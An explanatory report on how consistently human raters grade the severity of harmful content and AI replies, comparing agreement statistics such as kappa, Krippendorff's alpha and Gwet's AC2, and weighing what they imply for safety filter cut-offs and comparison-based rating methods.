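# How Reliably People Rank the Severity of Harm, and What That Means for Safety Filter Cut-offs

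## Severity scales, cut-offs and measures of agreement

A safety filter is software that blocks, flags or passes content according to a score for how harmful it is. Social media companies filter users' posts, and AI companies filter the prompts sent to a language model and the model's replies. AI companies often do the scoring with a guard model, which classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe so that another system can block the unsafe ones. A filter blocks or flags content when its score reaches the cut-off, a value the operator sets in advance.

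Developers hire raters (most research papers call them annotators) to label or score content, and use their grades to train or check the model that produces the scores. The grades often measure severity, meaning how bad people judge a harm to be, which is different from how likely the content is to count as harmful at all. Almost everyone would call a schoolyard insult an insult, but few would call it grave. A remark that could be a death threat or a joke is harder to classify, though a real threat would be grave. A cut-off on a severity score makes sense only to the extent that raters agree on what the levels mean.

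### From a rating to a filter decision

Raters usually grade severity on a short list of levels. Raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study from the data company Appen, graded the replies of eight AI models from 1, "not at all harmful", through mildly, moderately and very harmful to 5, "extremely harmful". This scale is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) defend ordinal scales for AI harms, arguing that precise numerical scores, where they exist, are often arbitrary or inconsistent.

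In an invented example, five raters use the five-level scale to grade the comment "Someone should run her out of town", posted under a news story about a town councillor. Their grades are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The three who chose 2 read the comment as a figure of speech, and the other two read it as a call to harass the councillor.

The developer now needs to turn five grades into one training target. A majority vote gives 2. The average is 3.0, but averaging treats the steps of the scale as equal, and on an ordinal scale they may not be. The developer could also use the share of raters who chose level 3 or higher, which is two out of five, or 0.4. This share estimates how likely a rater is to find the comment at least moderately harmful, so it is no longer a severity grade.

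A model then trains on many thousands of comments and their merged grades to predict the grades of new comments. If the developer used averages, the model might return 2.7 for the councillor comment because similar phrases in the training data averaged a little lower. The three-to-two split among the raters is already lost, because a comment that all five had graded 3 would have had the same training target.

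Last, the operator picks the cut-off. The filter passes the comment at 3 and flags it at 2.5. The raters chose neither the cut-off nor the method of merging their ratings, which the developer decided. If the developer had merged the ratings by majority, the model's target would have been 2, and the comment would probably have passed at both cut-offs.

### Order, levels and the line

Agreement between raters can mean at least three things, which a small example distinguishes. Rater A gives three comments severity grades of 1, 2 and 3, and rater B gives the same comments 2, 3 and 4.

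Raters A and B rank the comments in the same order, with the first lowest and the third highest. This is rank agreement, which ignores the levels they used. They never agree on the level, because B is stricter and grades every comment one level higher than A does. With a cut-off at 3, A's grades flag one comment and B's flag two.

Severity grades don't show where raters would put the cut-off, so a researcher who wants to know has to ask them what they would remove. If A wants to remove comments graded 3 or higher and B only those graded 4 or higher, both would still remove the third comment and nothing else. Two other raters may give every comment the same grade but disagree about removal, because one wants to remove everything above level 1 and the other would keep everything below level 5.

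### What the statistics measure

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the agreement measures commonly used in language research. The simplest is exact agreement, the share of items to which raters give the same label. It gives no credit for near misses and does not correct for chance, which can account for much of the agreement. Two raters who each randomly label 90 per cent of comments harmless will agree on 82 per cent of all comments.

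Cohen's kappa, for two raters, subtracts the luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Levels 2 and 3 are the only ones that both A and B use, and each rater uses each of them a third of the time, so P_e is 1/9 + 1/9, or 2/9. P_o is zero, so kappa is −0.29, which is worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two raters. It averages the share of rater pairs that match on each item, and calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels. Three of the ten rater pairs match on the councillor comment, so it contributes 0.3 to the average.

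Both versions penalize a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 2 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two ratings, and with quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of that distance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

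α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings paired without regard to item. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it copes with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For A and B, with squared distances, each comment shows a gap of one level, so D_o is 1. The six ratings in the pool (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4) form 15 pairs whose squared differences add up to 33, so D_e is 33/15, or 2.2. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/2.2, about 0.55.

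Krippendorff's alpha depends on how the analyst defines the distance between two ratings. Nominal alpha treats all disagreements as equal. Ordinal alpha penalises distant disagreements more than adjacent ones, and sets the distance between two levels by how many of the ratings lie between them. On an illustrative set of ratings with four raters and twelve items, Krippendorff obtains 0.74 with the nominal distance, 0.82 with the ordinal one and 0.85 with squared differences. Readers therefore need to know which distance a paper used to interpret its alpha. James describes nominal alpha for two raters as equivalent to Cohen's kappa, but the two differ slightly, because alpha pools the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement, while kappa keeps them separate, and alpha also corrects for small samples.

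Gwet's AC2 has the same form as weighted kappa but a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed the unweighted version, AC1, and Gwet (2015), in *On Krippendorff’s Alpha Coefficient*, gives the chance term for the weighted one:

P_e = T_w / (q(q − 1)) × Σ π_k(1 − π_k)

In this formula, q is the number of levels, T_w is the sum of all the weights, and π_k is the share of ratings at level k. The sum over levels is largest when raters use all levels equally often, and it shrinks towards zero as more of their ratings fall on a single level.

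The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Differences in how strictly raters score count as error in an absolute-agreement form but not in a consistency form. Forms for the average of several raters generally give higher values than those for a single rater. Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ) depends only on the order of the ratings, and James cautions that perfectly correlated raters can still be "systematically offset in their scores".

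For raters A and B the results are as follows.

| Statistic | What earns a high value | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | identical levels | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | identical levels, beyond chance | −0.29 |
| Fleiss' kappa | the same, with chance taken from pooled labels | −0.38 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | close levels | 0.18 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | close levels, with large gaps costing most | 0.57 |
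| Alpha, nominal | identical levels | −0.15 |
| Alpha, ordinal | close levels, by rank | 0.57 |
| Alpha, squared distances | close levels | 0.55 |
| AC2, quadratic weights, five-level scale | close levels, with little deducted when ratings cluster | 0.81 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | items differ more than raters do | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | the same spacing of items, whatever the strictness | 1 |
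| Rank correlation | the same order | 1 |

Three comments are too few to estimate anything, but the spread in the last column would remain in a larger sample with the same pattern. Rank correlation measures whether raters put the comments in the same order, while exact agreement, kappa and alpha depend on the levels they assign. None of these measures reflects the cut-off unless the analyst first converts the grades into flagged and not flagged. With the cut-off at 3, A and B match on two comments out of three and Cohen's kappa is 0.4. With the cut-off at 2 or 4, they still match on two out of three, but kappa drops to 0.

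### Labels such as "moderate"

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually taken from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still offered them as a guideline. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* compares this scale with a later one by Altman, which replaces "slight" with "poor" and "substantial" with "good". It adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used.

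Kappa also depends on choices the analyst makes, such as how to group the categories. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a health visitor and a general practitioner each judged the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13. Merging "poor" with "fair" raised it to 0.19, and merging "good" with "excellent" as well raised it to 0.31. Agreement went from "slight" to "fair" because the analyst had removed two boundaries on which the raters disagreed. For the same reason, a harm scale with two levels will tend to look more reliable than one with five.

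Changing the coefficient has a similar effect. For one diagnosis in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, the same ratings from two clinicians gave a kappa of 0.57 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.76 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects the "substantial" label because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and Landis and Koch wrote their bands for kappa.

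The usual convention for alpha is stricter. According to *Krippendorff's alpha*, Appen's guide for labelling projects, data with an alpha of 0.8 or above can be relied on, data between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and data below 0.667 should be discarded. These thresholds are clearer than an adjective, but they still do not account for how varied the rated items were.

### Ratings that cluster at one level

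Severity ratings tend to cluster at the harmless end of the scale. Of the ratings that Ford and colleagues collected, 67 per cent were at the lowest level, although professional testers had written the prompts to provoke harmful replies. This skew can make alpha low even when raters agree on most items.

Two raters might grade 100 comments and both give 94 of them a 1. On the other six they differ by one level, with each rater giving a 2 to three comments that the other graded 1. They agree exactly on 94 per cent of the comments, yet alpha is −0.03. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Observed disagreement is only 0.06, but expected disagreement is also low, at 0.058, because almost any two ratings drawn from the pool would both be 1s. If ten of the comments that both raters graded 1 were replaced with ten that both graded 5, the raters would still disagree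 about the same six comments by the same amount, but expected disagreement would rise to 2.9 and alpha to 0.98.

AC2 barely changes. With quadratic weights on a five-level scale, it is above 0.99 in both cases because its chance term is small whenever one level dominates. Gwet defends the small chance term by arguing that raters guess only some of the time, so a term that treats every rating as a guess deducts too much. Kappa behaves like alpha here. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for testing question-answering systems, explains that when nearly every item gets the same label, kappa depends almost entirely on the few items in the rarer category.

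Kappa and AC1 also diverge in real data when one category dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials. One item was whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, and the answer was nearly always "individual". Observed agreement on this item was 84 per cent, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The 95 per cent interval around that kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the estimate was nearly uninformative. On a quality score that divided the trials more evenly, observed agreement was 87 per cent, kappa was 0.74 and AC1 was 0.75. Zec and colleagues conclude that using AC1 might always be appropriate.

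That advice is doubtful for harm ratings. In the invented set of 100 comments, the two raters never agreed that a comment was harmful, yet AC2 was almost perfect. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models reason about relationships between people, attributes a low alpha on one of its scales to lopsided labels and adds that the value does not necessarily mean poor reliability overall. That is reasonable, but a filter has to catch the rare items, and a low alpha on lopsided data may mean either that raters cannot identify them or that the sample held too few of them to tell.

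Ford and colleagues report exact agreement, alpha and AC2 side by side, which shows how widely the measures can differ on the same ratings. For replies from Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 89 per cent of ratings at the lowest level, exact agreement was 64 per cent, alpha was 0.28 and AC2 was 0.96. The rule in Appen's guide would discard the ratings for four of the eight models, although AC2 for those four ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

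Clustering explains only part of the difference in alpha. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had about 81 per cent of their ratings at the lowest level, but alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's remaining ratings reached further up the scale, which raises expected disagreement. Its many flat refusals may also have raised alpha. Ford and colleagues gave refusals a separate level, 0, when they tabulated disagreements, and if they also used that level to calculate the coefficients, raters would have had an easy distinction to agree on. They seem likely to have done this or something similar, because two raters drawing labels at random from the five-level frequencies for Claude Sonnet 3.5 would match about 80 per cent of the time, well above the 64 per cent reported.

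Ford and colleagues take the high AC2 values as a sign of sound ordinal agreement, because raters who differed mostly differed by one step. But the most common disagreement was between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", which is where a filter meant to stop any harm has its cut-off.

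## Agreement when people grade severity on a scale

Published agreement figures for severity grades range from 0.09, barely better than chance, to 0.94, almost perfect. The raters include crowd workers and AI safety specialists, and the material they grade ranges from Instagram comments to imagined failures of AI products. Some of the spread comes from the choice of items and statistics, so the raters probably differ less than the figures do.

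### Crowd workers and specialists

The Insta-CTSR dataset contains 106,618 comments from 430 Instagram threads, each of which includes some cyberbullying. Five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, graded each comment as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports an ordinal alpha of 0.32 across all the comments. About 95,000 comments had a majority of "not cyberbullying" votes, so this figure partly measures agreement on whether a comment is bullying at all.

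To isolate severity, Bisharat and colleagues took the comments that at least three of the five raters considered bullying, and kept the 9,553 on which one severity level had more votes than any other. Alpha was 0.19 without the "not cyberbullying" votes. All five raters chose the same severity level for 392 comments, or 4.1 per cent. On a fifth of the comments, no label had more than two votes. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the selection excluded 1,757 bullying comments on which severity levels tied for the most votes. Including them would lower the unanimous share to 3.5 per cent.

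Specialists agreed even less when the material was vague. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications foresee harms. The study collected 989 harms that 42 participants had imagined, or had picked from the tool's suggestions, for features such as an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, graded the harms, with three raters for each. They marked on a four-level scale how strongly they agreed that "This harm will severely impact this stakeholder". Weighted kappa, averaged over pairs of raters, was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for a similar question about likelihood.

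The descriptions were vague. In the sample harm that Wang and colleagues showed participants, users of an application might lose money because of AI-introduced software flaws, but the description did not specify how much money or how many users. Raters who pictured different losses would give different grades even if they agreed on how bad each loss was. The scale may have added to the problem, since a rater can choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" either because the harm seems milder or because they are less certain.

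Agreement was also low for altered news items. In *T-IMPACT*, Singh, Yadav and Singh (2026) had three raters grade the severity of 500 items whose picture or headline an AI system had changed. Severity meant how far the edit changed the story, so adding glasses to a construction worker was low severity and removing the worker was high. Average ordinal agreement was 0.33 and exact agreement was 17 per cent. Two raters picking at random from low, medium and high would match a third of the time, so the 17 per cent probably covers only items on which all three raters matched, which would happen by chance about one time in nine. The rank correlation between each rater and the others was 0.43, so the raters differed considerably over the order of the items as well as their levels.

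### Written criteria and revised guidelines

One project measured agreement before and after revising its guidelines for grading how likely social media posts are to provoke physical violence in India (*HarmPot*, 2024). Level 0 is for posts with no potential to provoke violence, level 1 for posts that could do so in a few specific contexts, level 2 for posts that could in most contexts, and level 3 for posts that could in any context. These levels are closer to a measure of likelihood than of how severe the violence would be.

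Three raters graded the severity of about 500 posts in the first round, and their agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha. The team then clarified the guidelines and reorganised the other labels. For example, it merged race, ethnicity and nationality into one category and added categories for the grammatical mood of a sentence. Agreement rose to 0.53 in the second round. *HarmPot* attributes the increase to these revisions, but does not report which ones helped or whether the second round used the same posts.

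*BingoGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, reports one of the higher agreement figures and uses a more detailed rubric, with four severity levels defined separately for each of 11 topics. For invasion of privacy, a reply that discusses the subject is at level 1, general instructions are at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and actionable instructions at level 4. Six raters graded 200 replies, with at least three raters for each. Ordinal alpha was 0.67 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. Under this rubric, raters partly judge how specific a reply is instead of how bad it is, and specificity may be easier to agree on.

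But the way the replies were selected also made agreement easier. *BingoGuard* used language models to rewrite harmful replies to fit each severity level, and human raters discarded the rewrites that did not fit. The test set therefore consisted of replies that someone had already accepted as examples of a particular level. Replies that fall between two levels are common in ordinary use but were less likely to be included.

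### The order of categories and the grades of single items

Raters can rank categories of harm almost identically and still disagree about how severe a single item is. This happened in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a set of 175 prompts for testing whether language models harm disabled people. The prompts fall into 12 categories of harm, including physical harm, stereotyping and pity. Four raters with personal experience of disability graded every prompt, and all three authors served as raters.

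The raters graded harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also graded three dimensions of severity (how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person) as mild, moderate or severe. Alpha was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the severity dimensions. It was 0.86 for the type of disability that a prompt concerned, so the same people applied a factual label much more consistently. Kim and colleagues call the agreement on harmfulness "substantial", although 0.63 is just below the cut-off below which Appen's guide recommends discarding data.

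The raters also differed in strictness, with median harmfulness grades ranging from 2 to 4. At a cut-off of 3, the strictest rater's grades would flag more than half of the 175 prompts, and the most lenient rater's would flag fewer than half.

Despite this, the raters' rankings of the categories had a correlation of 0.99. If that figure compares all 12 categories, the rankings can differ by only one or two swaps between neighbouring categories. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater gave the highest grades to categories that matched their own experience of disability. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the raters' experiences affected their grades for those categories much more than their rankings.

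A category ranking uses averages, which can hide disagreement about single items. In an invented example, two raters each grade three prompts in two categories.

| | First category | Average | Second category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Rater B | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 |

Both raters grade the second category as more severe than the first, but they rank the prompts within each category in opposite orders. In the first category, a cut-off at 3 would flag only the third prompt under rater A's grades and only the first under rater B's.

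The raters in this example disagree more neatly than real ones would, but the same thing happens with ordinary random variation. DisaBench has about 15 prompts per category. Suppose two raters agree about how harmful the categories are but not about anything else, and their grades for single prompts have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging over 15 prompts reduces the variance specific to each rater to a fifteenth of its original size. Their category averages then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1/15), or about 0.94. A developer who saw only this figure would greatly overestimate how well the raters agreed on single prompts.

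Kim and colleagues also ran the prompts through three language models and had two raters label each of the 525 replies, on its own, as harmful or safe. The raters disagreed on 143 replies, or 27 per cent, and average Cohen's kappa was 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping and lowest on pity, where kappa was 0.09.

Prompts in the erasure category, which covers ignoring a disability where it is relevant, had one of the highest average harmfulness grades, 4.55 out of 5, but kappa for the replies was only 0.18. This kappa is imprecise because it is based on about 30 replies to ten prompts. Still, it suggests that people can agree that a kind of harm is serious without agreeing on which replies are examples of it.

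### The ends and the middle of the scale

Studies often find that raters agree most about items at the ends of a scale. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* analyses crowd ratings of 1,133 social media comments, with five ratings per comment. Raters agreed more about comments at the extremes than about those in the middle, and they agreed least about moderately hateful comments.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic if researchers sort items by their average grade. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of grades with an average of m cannot be higher than

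(m − 1)(5 − m)

This limit is 0 when the average is 1 or 5, and 4 when the average is 3. A comment can have an average close to 1 only if nearly everyone gave it a 1. A comment with an average of 3 could have received a 3 from every rater, or equal numbers of 1s and 5s. The middle group therefore mixes comments that people find moderately hateful with comments they disagree about. It would show more disagreement even if raters were no better at recognising extreme comments than moderate ones.

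Bisharat and colleagues break down the Insta-CTSR votes by the severity level that received the most, which allows a check that doesn't rely on averages. All five raters agreed on 16 per cent of the comments for which the leading level was severe, compared with 5 per cent for moderate and 2 per cent for mild. At least four agreed on 45, 28 and 22 per cent respectively. These figures fit the pattern of higher agreement at the ends of the scale, because mild is not an end here: "not cyberbullying" is below it. Chance is unlikely to explain them, since a rarely used level that came first by chance would usually lead by a narrow margin. But severe was the leading level for only 5 per cent of the comments, and the rest were in the part of the scale where agreement was lower.

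Raters also disagree about comments at the harmless end of the scale. In the large survey *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), all five raters agreed on 28 per cent of the comments with a median grade of "not at all toxic", compared with 15 per cent of all comments.

Most disagreements are between neighbouring levels, and Ford and colleagues' study of eight AI models gives fairly strong evidence of this. About 8 per cent of all its ratings were "mildly harmful" and 9 per cent were "extremely harmful". If different raters' grades were unrelated, a "not at all harmful" from one rater would have been paired with an "extremely harmful" from another about as often as with a "mildly harmful". But the pairing with "extremely harmful" almost never occurred, so the raters could clearly tell the two ends of the scale apart.

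Raters were less consistent at the top of the scale in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier study of four of the same models. Over 20 per cent of their disagreements about Pixtral 12B, the model with the most harmful replies, were at the high end. People who agree that a reply is very harmful may still disagree about how harmful it is.

T-IMPACT is a clearer exception. Singh and colleagues report exact agreement of 17.2 per cent and adjacent agreement of 46.5 per cent. Even if the second figure excludes exact matches, raters were more than one level apart in 36 per cent of cases. On a three-level scale, that means one rater chose low and another chose high. Singh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their raters often agreed on the broad region of the scale and differed between neighbouring levels.

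Disagreement between neighbouring levels can also matter a great deal, depending on where the boundary lies. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a dataset of 1,275 prompts that were difficult for a classifier. Raters labelled the prompts "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful", so the two middle levels record doubt rather than moderate severity. More than one rater labelled 225 of the prompts, which gave 945 pairs of labels. Both labels were "completely harmful" in 24 per cent of the pairs and "completely safe" in 16 per cent. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as showing that raters agree most on clear cases, although the shares also depend on how often raters used each level.

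Ferrao and colleagues add that raters mostly disagreed between neighbouring levels, not across the boundary between safe and harmful. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbouring levels on opposite sides of that boundary. When the four levels were merged into two classes, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. If about half of the labels were harmful, raters disagreed about whether a prompt was safe or harmful in a little over a fifth of pairs of labels.

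### Why the figures are hard to compare

The main results are as follows.

| Source | What people graded | Levels | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | Instagram comments | 4 | 5 crowd workers per comment | ordinal alpha 0.32 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | bullying comments only | 3 | the same | ordinal alpha 0.19 |
| Wang and colleagues | imagined harms from AI applications | 4 | 3 of 7 specialists per harm | weighted kappa 0.09 |
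| Singh and colleagues | altered news items | 3 | 3 | ordinal agreement 0.33 |
| *HarmPot* | posts linked to violence in India | 4 | 3 | 0.25, then 0.53 |
| *BingoGuard* | AI replies written to fit a level | 4 | at least 3 of 6 per reply | ordinal alpha 0.67 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | borderline prompts | 4, merged into 2 | 2 or more per prompt | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues | prompts about disability | 3 | 4 with experience of disability | alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
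| Van Doren and Ford | replies of four AI models | 5 | 17, about 16 per reply | alpha 0.80 |
| Ford and colleagues | replies of eight AI models | 5 | 17, then 12 | alpha 0.28 to 0.94, AC2 0.77 to 0.96 |

Alpha depends heavily on the choice of items, because it rises with their variety even if the raters are no more consistent. Ferrao and colleagues reduced that variety by keeping only prompts to which their classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, which removed the easy cases at both ends. *BingoGuard* increased it by creating replies for every level. Van Doren and Ford's overall alpha of 0.80 is also partly due to variety, because it pools models with very different rates of harmful replies. When calculated separately for each model, alpha was 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 0.69 for Pixtral 12B, 0.79 for Qwen VL Plus and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

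Selection affects comparisons of pairs in the same way. *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that control robots, gives each hazard a severity score averaged from two language models and sorts the hazards into four levels. As a check, people compared 30 pairs of hazards and agreed with the models' order for 93 per cent of the pairs. Every pair combined hazards from two different levels, so the check could not show whether people would agree about hazards within a level. The 95 per cent interval is also wide, from about 79 to 98 per cent, because there were only 30 pairs.

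Measured agreement can depend as much on which levels an analyst includes as on which items are rated. When Bisharat and colleagues put the "not cyberbullying" votes back into their analysis of the 9,553 bullying comments, alpha fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The researchers had selected only comments that a majority of raters considered bullying, so the remaining "not cyberbullying" votes added disagreement within comments but did little to distinguish one comment from another.

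Two analyses of the same grades can also give different results. Ford and colleagues reused the 47,408 ratings from Van Doren and Ford's study and added new ones for four later models. For the reused ratings, alpha fell from 0.53 in the first paper to 0.28 in the second for Claude Sonnet 3.5, rose from 0.82 to 0.94 for GPT-4o, and stayed at 0.69 for Pixtral 12B. A different distance between levels or a different treatment of refusals could explain the changes.

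Refusals complicate the measurement of agreement because raters flagged them separately from other harmless replies. In the first study, raters disagreed most often over whether a reply was a refusal or an ordinary harmless answer, which is not a disagreement about severity. Van Doren and Ford blame the low alpha for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on its frequent refusals. But in Ford and colleagues' breakdown, raters flagged refusals in 13 per cent of their ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and in 63 per cent for GPT-4o, which had the highest alpha. Frequent refusals therefore cannot fully explain the low alpha, although raters may have found some models' refusals easier to recognise than others'.

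Only the second study reports AC2. Clustered ratings barely lower this measure, so it reverses some of the comparisons based on alpha. Alpha shows much better agreement on Pixtral 12B than on GPT-5 and the two Claude models, but AC2 is lower for Pixtral 12B, at 0.77, than for the other three, which are all above 0.9.

The effects of the number of levels and the raters' expertise are harder to assess. Scales with fewer levels tend to produce higher agreement, but the material being rated can matter more. The DisaBench raters agreed more when they graded prompts on five levels than when they sorted replies into harmful and safe. Expertise does not explain the order of the table either, since Wang and colleagues' specialists had the lowest agreement. The studies differ in too many ways for a comparison of any two to isolate the effect of training or expertise.

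### Causes of disagreement

An agreement figure does not show why raters disagree. In the earlier example, alpha with squared distances was 0.55 for raters A and B, who disagreed only because B was stricter. Now suppose that two other raters, C and D, give the same pairs of grades, but which of them is stricter changes from one comment to the next.

| | First comment | Second comment | Third comment |
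|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rater D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Alpha for C and D is also 0.55, because alpha does not depend on which rater gave which grade. Subtracting one level from each of B's grades would remove all the disagreement between A and B, but no such correction would work for C and D. Rank correlation does differ between the pairs, at 1 for A and B and 0.5 for C and D.

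Researchers can estimate how strict each rater is if they know who gave each grade. Van Doren and Ford modelled whether a rater would consider a reply harmful, allowing for differences between raters and between prompts. The standard deviation between raters was 0.66 on a log-odds scale, so a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had almost twice the odds of calling the same reply harmful. Prompts varied about three times as much, with a standard deviation of 1.92. Insta-CTSR does not identify its raters, so researchers cannot do the same analysis on it.

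Even if researchers had a good estimate of each rater's strictness, the remaining disagreement could have several causes. Raters may have been careless, read an ambiguous comment differently or understood the severity levels differently. They may also have understood the comment and the levels in the same way but disagreed about how bad the comment was. Researchers would need to have raters grade the same items again to check for carelessness, and ask them how they had interpreted a comment.

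Bisharat and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement among their raters comes from the subjectivity of the task, not from vague instructions, because the raters had a rubric with examples. Kim and colleagues argue similarly, since their raters used one set of guidelines but agreed well on physical harm and poorly on pity. Neither argument is conclusive, because a rubric can be clear about one kind of harm and vague about another.

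The *HarmPot* results are a further reason for caution. Although the levels had written definitions, agreement doubled after the team revised its categories and guidelines, so some of the original disagreement may have come from the instructions. The team then held focus groups to learn why raters still disagreed. It judged most of the remaining disagreements reasonable, stopped trying to reduce them and decided to publish each rater's labels separately.

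## Comparison experiments and the averaging of many raters

In a comparison experiment, a rater sees two or more items together and chooses the worst instead of assigning each one a severity level. This avoids disagreements about levels. Researchers then calculate a score for each item from many such choices, and they can use these scores to train a filter.

### How comparisons become scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two comments and picks the more severe. Raters A and B from the earlier example, who differed only in strictness, would answer every such question the same way. Suppose a rater's grade for comment i is the comment's severity, s_i, plus the rater's own strictness, b. The choice between comments i and j then depends on

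(s_i + b) − (s_j + b) = s_i − s_j

and strictness cancels out. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale makes no difference either, because it changes a rater's grades but not their order. Strictness about only some kinds of comment does not cancel out. A rater who minds swearing more than other people do will still pick the comment with the swear word more often.

Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, since 1,000 comments make 499,500 pairs. Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed in 1991, needs far fewer questions. Each question shows a rater several items, usually four, and asks for the most and the least severe. In an invented example, a rater sees these comments about the town councillor:

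- "She never answers letters."
- "She is a liar."
- "Someone should run her out of town."
- "I know which bus she takes, and she'll be sorry."

The rater picks the bus comment as the most severe and the one about letters as the least. These two choices settle the order within five of the six pairs. Only the order of "She is a liar" and "Someone should run her out of town" remains unknown.

For 1,000 comments, researchers might generate 2,000 random sets of four, so that each comment appears in eight sets with different companions. Several raters judge each set, and a simple count gives the scores:

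score = (times chosen as most severe − times chosen as least severe) / times judged

If six raters judge each set, every comment receives 48 judgments. A comment that raters chose as most severe 20 times and as least severe 5 times has a score of (20 − 5)/48, or 0.31. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

With pairs, researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each item a position, u, and estimates the positions from the probability that a rater judges item i worse than item j:

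P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Raters choose each of two items equally often when both are at the same position on the scale, and choose the higher one 73 per cent of the time when they are one unit apart.

### Comparisons against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on the same 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive or negative each term was, so the experiment did not measure harm. For the rating scale, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of about 6,400 sets of four terms, so both methods collected the same total number of answers.

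The measure of success was split-half reliability, the correlation between scores computed from two random halves of the answers. It was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was larger when there were fewer answers, and best-worst scaling needed only 30 per cent as many answers as ratings to reach 0.95. With all the answers included, the two methods produced similar rankings, which had a correlation of 0.93.

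Comparison helped most with phrases that were hard to rate. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", split-half reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. These phrases cover a narrow range of sentiment, where any difference in random error affects reliability more. Comments close to a filter's cut-off also cover a narrow range, so comparison might help most there, if the result carries over to harm.

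Kiritchenko and Mohammad's result may not carry over fully to severity of harm, because people agree more easily on sentiment. One worker's sentiment ratings had an average correlation of 0.9 with the mean of the other workers' ratings, while the corresponding rank correlation for the altered news items in T-IMPACT was 0.43. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also counted one best-worst answer as equal to one rating, although it requires reading four terms and making two choices. They did not measure effort, and the reduction in raters' time is probably smaller than the reduction in answers.

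Comparison had a smaller advantage in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied how people judge the look of images. The rank correlation between a single rater and the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Raters used the five-level scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 and a share of 1s and 5s from 10 to 81 per cent. Ratings still captured much of the shared order, which left less for comparison to improve. Personal habits also affected the paired comparisons, since some raters never declared a tie and one did so in 26 per cent of comparisons.

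### Offensive comments and harmful replies

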